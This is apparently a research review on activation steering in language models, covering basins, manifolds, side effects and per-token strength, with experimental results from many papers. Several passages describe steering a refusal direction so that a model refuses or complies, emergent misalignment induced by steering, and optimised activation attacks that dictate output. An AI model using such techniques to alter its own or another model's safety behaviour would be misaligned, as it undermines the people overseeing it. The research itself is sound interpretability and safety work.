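If natural activations lie in separate basins, steering might work by moving an activation from one basin to another. Finlayson and colleagues first tested this on refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction from the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, and mapped how much the layers stretch the space along it.

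When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in a basin on the compliance side, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", its activations lay in the refusal basin. For the harmless question, Finlayson and colleagues then moved the activations of only the first response token to the point of lowest speed on the refusal side. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too.

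The activations at later tokens are weak evidence that the basin held them there, because a model that has written the start of a refusal is processing refusal text, which would produce such activations anyway. The experiment also doesn't show whether the activation had to reach the basin or only had to move far enough in the refusal direction. Comparing pushes that stop just before and just after the barrier would help to distinguish these explanations.

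### Choosing the push for each token

A second experiment tested whether basins can improve steering. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, Finlayson and colleagues subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia from the averages for Chinese and Greek Wikipedia to get two steering vectors. Maps along these two directions showed one basin per language, with the largest for English, the main language of the training data. When they rotated activations toward Chinese, the model produced English tokens from activations in the first basin and Chinese tokens from those in the second.

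Their adaptive method uses these basins to set the steering strength for each token. It finds the basin that contains the unsteered activation, then moves the activation to the deepest other speed minimum in the steering direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, which often happens when the model is already about to write Chinese, the method leaves the activation unchanged. In fewer than 0.5% of cases, it finds no second minimum and uses a fixed strength.

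They compared this method with the unscaled steering vector, with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia, and with an "oracle" that picks, for each token, the strength that best suppresses non-Chinese output. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese, for 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining predicted tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

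| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled vector | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

On web text, the adaptive method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens than the tuned strength (1.6 percentage points). That is 37% of the possible improvement, as measured by the oracle. On Wikipedia, the source used for tuning, it achieved only 9% of the possible improvement. Even the oracle could not switch every token to Chinese, mainly because some tokens have to complete a word already begun.

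This is the strongest evidence that the basins matter for behaviour, because the method finds a good strength from the speed curve without checking the language of the output. But other ways of adapting the strength might also beat a fixed one. Long activations presumably need longer pushes, so a comparison with a method that turns every activation by the same angle would show how much the basins add to the gain. The rule that leaves some activations unchanged may also account for part of it. The test counts single tokens, so it does not show whether the Chinese text makes sense.

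### Activations on a curved surface

In a third account, activations lie on or near a curved surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a globe is three-dimensional, but two coordinates can specify any place on its surface. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such surfaces in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses them to count characters when predicting where to break a line of text. Families of sparse features divide each surface into parts, so features and surfaces can describe the same activations.

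*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two descriptions are related. If every activation is a sum of a few features with positive strengths, the surface is the "spiky" set of flat pieces from the earlier calculation. If the strengths of some features depend strongly on one another, the pieces can bend into loops and other curved shapes.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied one such loop in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days lay in order around a closed loop. They then moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps. The probability shifted steadily through the days in between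 when they followed the loop, but jumped between days that are not neighbours when they took a straight line across the inside of it. On some of their tasks, an unrelated token became more probable near the middle of the line than any of the expected answers.

The number of dimensions in such surfaces is hard to estimate. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a peak of about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that common estimators are unreliable. The true number of dimensions cannot increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of all three language models they tested. The estimators also greatly underestimate the number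 of dimensions when it is high. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) makes only the weaker claim that a low-dimensional surface is a useful approximation of where activations lie.

### What the three accounts predict for a random push

Almost all of a random push moves the activation off the surface rather than along it, as with the flat pieces in the earlier calculation. If the surface has 20 dimensions in a space of 4,096, a push as long as the activation would move it along the surface by only 7% of that length. A random push therefore hardly changes what the activation represents.

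The surface account does not cover how later layers respond to the rest of the push, and training does not directly determine that response. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that it comes mostly from the random weights a network had before training. Mackey and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the response can change arbitrarily while the model's outputs on text stay the same. They also trained a small modification that erased concepts from a readout of the model's activations without changing its outputs. Two models could therefore write identical text but respond differently to random pushes, so having activations on a surface would not be enough to make a model robust.

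Later layers might be insensitive to most directions off the surface. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation has no effect on the output. If this refers to squared length, the remaining part is still 24% to 37% as long as the full perturbation, but it doesn't change the output in a consistent direction. This would explain the weak effect without any attraction, but it would not explain a plateau with a sharp edge.

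Steering experiments suggest that a large push off the surface does harm. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, attribute the loss of coherence under strong steering to activations leaving the surface, but they inferred the distance from the strength of the push and did not measure it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) held both the norm and the strength of the steered concept constant, and found that turning the activation in other directions still made the model's behaviour worse, with larger turns doing more damage.

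Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a separate network on a billion activations to turn noisy activations into realistic ones. When they used it to repair steered activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the text became more fluent while expressing the steered concept just as strongly. This suggests that the model's own layers had not fully returned the activations to a natural region, since the repair should otherwise have made little difference. But steering often required vectors at least as long as the activations, so the layers may still correct smaller changes.

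All three accounts can explain why a random push has less effect than one along a feature. A push along a feature could cross a threshold, move the activation toward another basin or follow the surface. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that pushes along the wealth and gender directions had a larger effect than random ones for at least 63% of the texts at every angle.

The accounts differ more clearly in what happens to the deviation inside the model. If each feature has its own threshold, a random deviation can stay in the residual stream without affecting later layers. If basins attract activations, small deviations should shrink in every direction, including along features. If the layers pull activations back to a surface, only the part of the deviation that leads off the surface should shrink.

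A good test of this would be to move an activation on the loop of weekdays a short way from Tuesday toward Wednesday, separately move it the same distance from Tuesday in a random direction, and measure both deviations after every later layer. Wurgaft and colleagues found steady changes along the loop, which seems to count against a separate basin for each day. However, they intervened at layer 28 of 32, which may have left too few layers for plateaus to become sharp. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that this takes many layers in GPT-2 Large. Basins and surfaces could also exist together. Finlayson and colleagues expect that very similar activations, such as those for the same token in slightly different contexts, may lie on a low-dimensional surface.

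## Changing one behaviour and nothing else: why precise edits are hard

A precise edit changes the target behaviour and leaves all others as they were, for every prompt. When researchers steer a model from English into Chinese, they often check little besides the language of the output, though the text may also have become shorter, less accurate or less polite.

A model that barely responds to random pushes may also tolerate small random errors in the chosen direction. But the errors in a steering vector are often systematic, so this tolerance doesn't necessarily make precise edits easy.

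### Overlapping features

If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding 10 units along the first also adds 1 unit to the reading of the second. If both directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, the same addition would typically change the second reading by only about 0.16 units. Real features can overlap much more. Active SAE directions in GPT-2 small have an average cosine similarity of 0.29, at which the second reading would rise by 2.9 units.

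An obvious remedy is to subtract the overlapping part. If v is the steering direction and f the feature to protect, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

v′ = v − (v · f) f

At a cosine of 0.1 between v and f, removing the part of the push that lies along f eliminates the effect on f and reduces the effect along v only from 10 units to 9.9. But each independent feature we protect leaves one fewer dimension for the push. After 4,095 of them, only one direction is left, and it may have little to do with the target. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, no push can leave all the other readings unchanged.

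If later layers ignored weak readings, small overlaps would not matter. The amount of interference in real models is therefore a question for experiments.

### Steering one of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering toward one behaviour affects 66 others, from concision to refusal. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made a direction for each behaviour by contrasting prompts that express it with prompts that suppress it. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They applied each of these directions at five strengths as the model responded to 96 prompts, and another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

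Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, so each steered behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected nine.

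Some of these side effects are hardly errors, since a more concise answer usually has to explain less, whichever method makes it concise. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. But about half of the significant effects stayed largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern, and response length explained at most 19% of them.

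The effects of all the steering vectors on the 67 scores had a participation ratio of only 4.6 to 4.9, so they varied mainly in about five independent ways. If these were the only ways the vectors could change the scores, most combinations of changes would be impossible, including most changes to a single score. Weaker independent effects also exist, so the ratio is not a strict limit, but it suggests that combining these vectors would rarely give a precise edit.

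### Why cosines are a poor guide to side effects

Overlap between steering vectors doesn't seem to explain most of their side effects. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained only 23%. A vector whose cosine with the refusal direction was small could still affect refusals. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which steering vectors for personality traits still interfered with each other after researchers had made them orthogonal.

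The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot capture side effects that depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

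The direction that produces a behaviour can also differ from the direction that reveals it. Ong and colleagues therefore estimated a side effect as

effect of i on j ≈ (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, and W is a matrix that predicts what becomes of it a few layers later. The vector rⱼ is a linear probe that recognises behaviour j there. Both W and rⱼ come from ordinary text without steering. Swapping i and j changes the result, as it should.

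For behaviours left out when fitting the method, the predicted and measured profiles of side effects had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Two halves of the measured data agreed with each other much better, at 0.83 to 0.91. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%. Side effects are therefore partly predictable, but most of their variation is still unexplained.

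### When the steering direction is slightly wrong

Even if features did not overlap, researchers would still have to estimate their directions. If an estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, a push of 10 units moves the activation 8 units along the true direction and 6 units at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. To move the activation the full 10 units along the true direction, the push has to be 12.5 units long, which also moves it 7.5 units at right angles.

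The harm depends on the direction of those 6 units of error. If the direction is random in 4,096 dimensions, they change a typical feature's reading by only about 0.09. Like other random pushes, this error would barely alter the model's behaviour. But suppose the prompts that express a behaviour are also more formal than those that don't. The difference between their average activations then includes formality, and all 6 units might go into that one feature. More prompts of the same kind would reduce the random error but not the error from formality.

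Such accidental differences affect steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites research in which spurious biases accounted for much of a vector's effect on individual inputs. Some concepts in that research were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector made the target behaviour less likely.

### Pushes that are too weak or too strong

A steering vector also needs the right length. If it is too short, the activation stays on its plateau and the model's behaviour barely changes. If it is too long, the text becomes incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. At a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 answers were still coherent, and at a strength of 5, only 4 were.

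Many researchers therefore search for a usable strength by trial and error. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical activation size, and for each SAE direction chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the output was incoherent. The usable strength can also depend on how the text starts. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tried eight strengths at each of 28 layers to control how stormy a story was. Steering from calm to storm was easy, but steering back was harder.

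A narrow usable range does not require a plateau. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived one from a simplified model with no layers after the push. There, steering with strength α changes the probability p(z) of a token z to

p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · e^(αM(z′))

where M(z) is the amount by which one unit of steering raises the token's logit, and the sum runs over all tokens. A token becomes more probable as long as its M is above the current average. But stronger steering favours tokens with a high M, so the average rises. Almost every token that gains at first therefore reaches a peak and then declines, and in the end only the tokens with the highest M are left.

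For example, suppose that one unit of steering leaves the logit of an ordinary word unchanged, raises that of a suitable word on the target topic by 2, and raises that of an extreme word by 3. The three words start with probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% in prompt A, and 99%, 0.99% and 0.01% in prompt B.

| Steering strength | Suitable word, prompt A | Extreme word, prompt A | Suitable word, prompt B | Extreme word, prompt B |
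|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 44% | 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 10% | 56% | 7% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The best strength is 2.5 for prompt A and 3.3 for prompt B. A strength of 1 has a clear effect in prompt A but hardly any in prompt B. A strength of 5 makes the extreme word the most probable in both. If the model chose that word at every step, its output would resemble the repetitive text that strong steering often produces.

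Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted pattern in eleven language models and recommend adapting the strength to the prompt. Their theory assumes that each concept is a separate set of words and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. In a real model, prompts would also differ in how far an activation must move to leave its plateau. If one activation must move 5 units and another 15, but the text breaks down at 12 in both cases, no single strength works for both. For this reason, the experiment with language basins used a strength chosen for each token.

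### More than 800 ways to make a model write code

A steering vector can work even if almost all of it is unrelated to the target behaviour. Evidence for this came from MELBO, a method that adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts the vector's direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Researchers then read the steered text to find out what the vector does. One such vector made a model write code in response to unrelated prompts.

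A search found more than 800 other vectors with the same effect, each at right angles to all those found before it. The later vectors had to be longer, with lengths rising from about 7 to about 20.

When two vectors at right angles have the same effect, the model may still have only one direction for code. Readers of the result proposed that every vector contains a little of this direction, which is a simpler explanation than two separate ways of representing code. The squared cosines between a set of orthogonal vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors have the same cosine with the code direction, that cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The first version of the explanation assumed a cosine of 0.3, which at most 11 orthogonal vectors could have.

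A cosine of 0.035 can be enough if the vector is long. With that cosine, a vector of length 20 pushes the activation about 0.7 units along the code direction, as far as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. The other 99.9% of the longer vector's squared length would be irrelevant to writing code. The explanation works only if the model already tolerates nearly 20 units of other changes, so it cannot account for that robustness.

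This account has two difficulties. If 0.7 units along the code direction were enough to make the model write code, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also do so, because in 2,048 dimensions about that fraction have a cosine of at least 0.035 with any given direction. The account also predicts that the average of the 800 vectors should work as well as each one, because averaging preserves the part they share and cancels the rest. The average worked only after the researchers made it longer. A shared direction therefore probably plays a part, but the rest of each vector may help too, for instance by moving the activation off its plateau.

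A vector that produces the target behaviour may not represent that behaviour, and it may also change other behaviours. Two vectors that both make a model write code could have different side effects. Removing one vector's direction from the activations might not stop the model from writing code, since hundreds of other directions produce the same behaviour.

### When steering fails on some prompts

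An edit also has to work across prompts. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked why steering works reliably for some behaviours and not for others. Braun used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-answer questions, where one answer to each question matched a given behaviour or personality trait. Each steering vector was the average difference in activations between matching and non-matching answers.

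Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose the differences all have length 1 and the cosine between any two is 0.04. With many examples, each has a cosine of about √0.04 = 0.2 with their average, so a push of 10 units along the average moves the activation only 2 units along the difference for any one question. If the cosine between any two is 0.64, the same push moves it 8 units along that difference.

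Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activations for matching and non-matching answers were well separated along the steering direction. If the two groups overlap, the same push may move one activation into the matching group but leave another outside it. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

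Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared vectors made from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. They also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests reliability depends more on the behaviour than on how the vector was made. However, all the tests used one model and questions with only two answers.

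### When methods do not carry over to other models

A method that works in one model may fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had used only a few models.

Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and a task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested both at different layers on 11 tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating words. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads and the strength. Results differed greatly between models, and many models did not improve at all.

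The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the next-token probabilities computed from an early layer with those from the last layer, without changing activations. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Of the other eight models, five stayed the same and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually across the layers, but in the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, correct and incorrect answers became probable at the same layer.

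### Steering only the attention heads that matter

A change to the residual stream reaches every later block, so changing fewer parts of a model might reduce side effects. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the attention heads that control a behaviour. They took pairs of prompts such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" and recorded the model's two answers. While the model processed the prose prompt, they replaced one head's output with its output for the verse prompt and measured how much this raised the probability of the verse answer relative to the prose answer. After testing every head, they steered only those with the largest effects.

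They tested this on refusal, flattery and verse in three models with about 11 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all combinations of strength and number of heads, the success rate was 40%, compared with 34% for heads chosen with linear probes and 27% for heads chosen at random. Choosing heads at random is a much stronger baseline than using a random direction, because those heads still received a vector for the target behaviour.

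Steering only a few heads also seemed to widen the range of usable strengths. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered all the heads in Qwen1.5-14B to induce refusals, 94% of answers succeeded at a strength of 1 but only 6% at a strength of 2. When they steered the top 5% of heads, at least 70% succeeded at every strength from 4 to 9. They did not test strengths below 1, so steering all the heads may also work at lower strengths.

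The method's success varied across behaviours and sets of prompts. For flattery, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed on every prompt in the original set. On new sets of prompts, the success rate was only 10% to 30% for flattery, 40% to 80% for refusal, and 20% to 80% for verse. The researchers expect choosing individual heads to matter more for finer distinctions, or for changing several behaviours at once, but they did not test this.

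### Repairing 13 of 27 wrong answers

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported an edit aimed at individual mistakes. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions about logical reasoning, then reworded them in ways meant to preserve their meaning. Occasionally, a correct answer became wrong. To repair it, they compared the output of the attention block in layer 54 at the last token for the two versions. They added the difference, the original question's output minus the reworded question's, while the model processed the reworded version.

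This corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers. For each wrong answer, Hu and colleagues also tried four random vectors of the same length that changed the length of the block's output by the same amount. None of the 108 random vectors corrected an answer.

The method worked less well as a general improvement. In an earlier test, Hu and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to all reworded questions, including those the model still answered correctly, and found no clear average benefit. The edit reduced the difference between the activations for the original and reworded questions by about 10%, so bringing activations closer to normal did not by itself improve the answers. They then concentrated on wrong answers, settled on a new rule, and tested it on new questions. The average effect over all the reworded questions was still not clearly different from zero. Some rewordings had made the model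 more confident in the correct answer, and the edit could undo that gain.

The difference might also have contained only the correct letter and nothing about the question. To test this, Hu and colleagues presented the same questions with the answer options in four different orders. They compared each edit with edits from other questions that had the same correct letter. The question's own edit corrected 16 of 37 wrong answers. Edits from other questions worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random vectors in none of 148. The letter therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

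These edits depended strongly on the exact prompt. Of the 32 rewordings that led to a wrong answer in at least one order of the answer options, 28 did so in only one order. The researchers also had to compute each edit from the original question with its options in the same order, and someone who has that question and knows that the model answers it correctly does not need the repair.

Robustness to random changes does not hold for every model, layer and size of change. Hu and colleagues found that, in Gemma 4 31B, random changes of the same length as the correction strongly disrupted answers that had been correct. They made these changes to the whole activation at layer 38 rather than to one attention block's output.

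### Choosing the direction that disturbs the output least

An ordinary steering method treats all directions as equally costly, although the output responds much more to some than to others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, estimated the cost of a small push δ as

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

The Jacobian J describes how the push changes the last activation, and H describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to that activation. If q is the direction in which the target concept increases fastest, the push that produces a given increase with the least overall change to those probabilities is proportional to G⁻¹q rather than q. When G has no exact inverse, the method uses an approximate inverse.

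Suppose there are only two directions, and a push of δ₁ along the first and δ₂ along the second disturbs the output by ½ · 100δ₁² + ½ · δ₂². Suppose also that both directions contribute equally to the concept, so the push must satisfy δ₁ + δ₂ = 1. A push along q is (0.5, 0.5) and disturbs the output by about 12.6. The push that disturbs the output least is about (0.01, 0.99), which disturbs it by about 0.5. This second push is 40% longer than the first but disturbs the output only about a twenty-fifth as much, so shortening a steering vector is not always the best way to reduce its side effects.

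*FishBack* tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". For each change, the researchers adjusted each method's strength until all the methods gave the new form the same probability, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens had changed relative to one another. The table divides this side effect for each of the other methods by FishBack's.

| Comparison (median ratio) | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
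|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive direction | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| FishBack with all directions treated as equally costly | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack therefore usually reduced this kind of side effect, but in about 30% of cases the contrastive direction disturbed the other tokens less. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. In the deepest layers tested, FishBack's advantage over the version with equal penalties was no longer significant. The comparison also excludes cases in which either method failed to reach the target probability.

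An edit that barely changes the prediction of the next token can still change other behaviours. *FishBack* measured one prediction at a time, while the side effects in the study of 67 behaviours developed over whole answers. A push can also leave one answer unchanged but affect the answer to a later question, as the noise did in Fornasiere and colleagues' experiments. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* measures distance similarly, counting movement in directions that leave the output unchanged as zero. Such a method depends on which outputs the researchers include.

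The matrix G gives another estimate of how few directions matter to the output. In the early and middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter models, its effective rank was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions, although the approximation could not have found more than 50. A random change mostly misses these directions, but an attacker can search for them. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) showed that optimised changes to activations can dictate what a model writes.

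### Steering along a curve

Another approach is to follow the curved surface on which activations may lie. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) transform activations with a polynomial so that a straight path in the new space is curved in the original. They move the activation along this path, then restore the part of it that the transformation did not capture.

To test the idea, they generated artificial data on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. When the patches were strongly curved, their method strayed about a third as far from the surface as straight steering did. On nearly flat patches, the method had little advantage. In Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, it also changed traits such as power-seeking and enthusiasm more effectively than straight steering, particularly where the estimated geometry was most distorted.

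These results are better evidence for stronger steering than for fewer side effects. An activation can stay on the surface and still move to a point that represents a different tone, topic or level of detail.

### When simple steering works well enough

For many purposes, an edit does not have to be precise. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B on common-sense and maths questions. Accuracy changed smoothly with steering strength and was higher than without steering over a broad range of strengths, although it began to fall at the highest strength tested. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that, for some models and tasks, steering all the attention heads at once worked as well as steering a chosen few.

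Simple steering is most likely to work when the behaviour is a clear choice between two options, such as English or Chinese, and the activations for the two are well separated. It also works better at moderate strength and on prompts that resemble those used to make the vector. It is more suitable when the user cares about the average effect and can accept some changes in style. A safety measure that must work on every prompt and leave everything else unchanged needs much stronger evidence.

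The alternative is often to ask the model for the desired behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured how clearly the concept appeared in the answers and checked for side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals.

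No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. Among the steering methods, stronger effects on the target generally came with larger side effects. Methods that learned their intervention from examples tended to offer a better trade-off than methods that simply averaged activations. With prompts in other languages, the target effect often survived, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

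Steering still had one advantage over prompting, since users can adjust its strength continuously and push a concept further. In Gemma-2-9B, one learned method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a 0-to-2 scale. Its side-effect measures, converted to a common scale, worsened by an average of 0.12.
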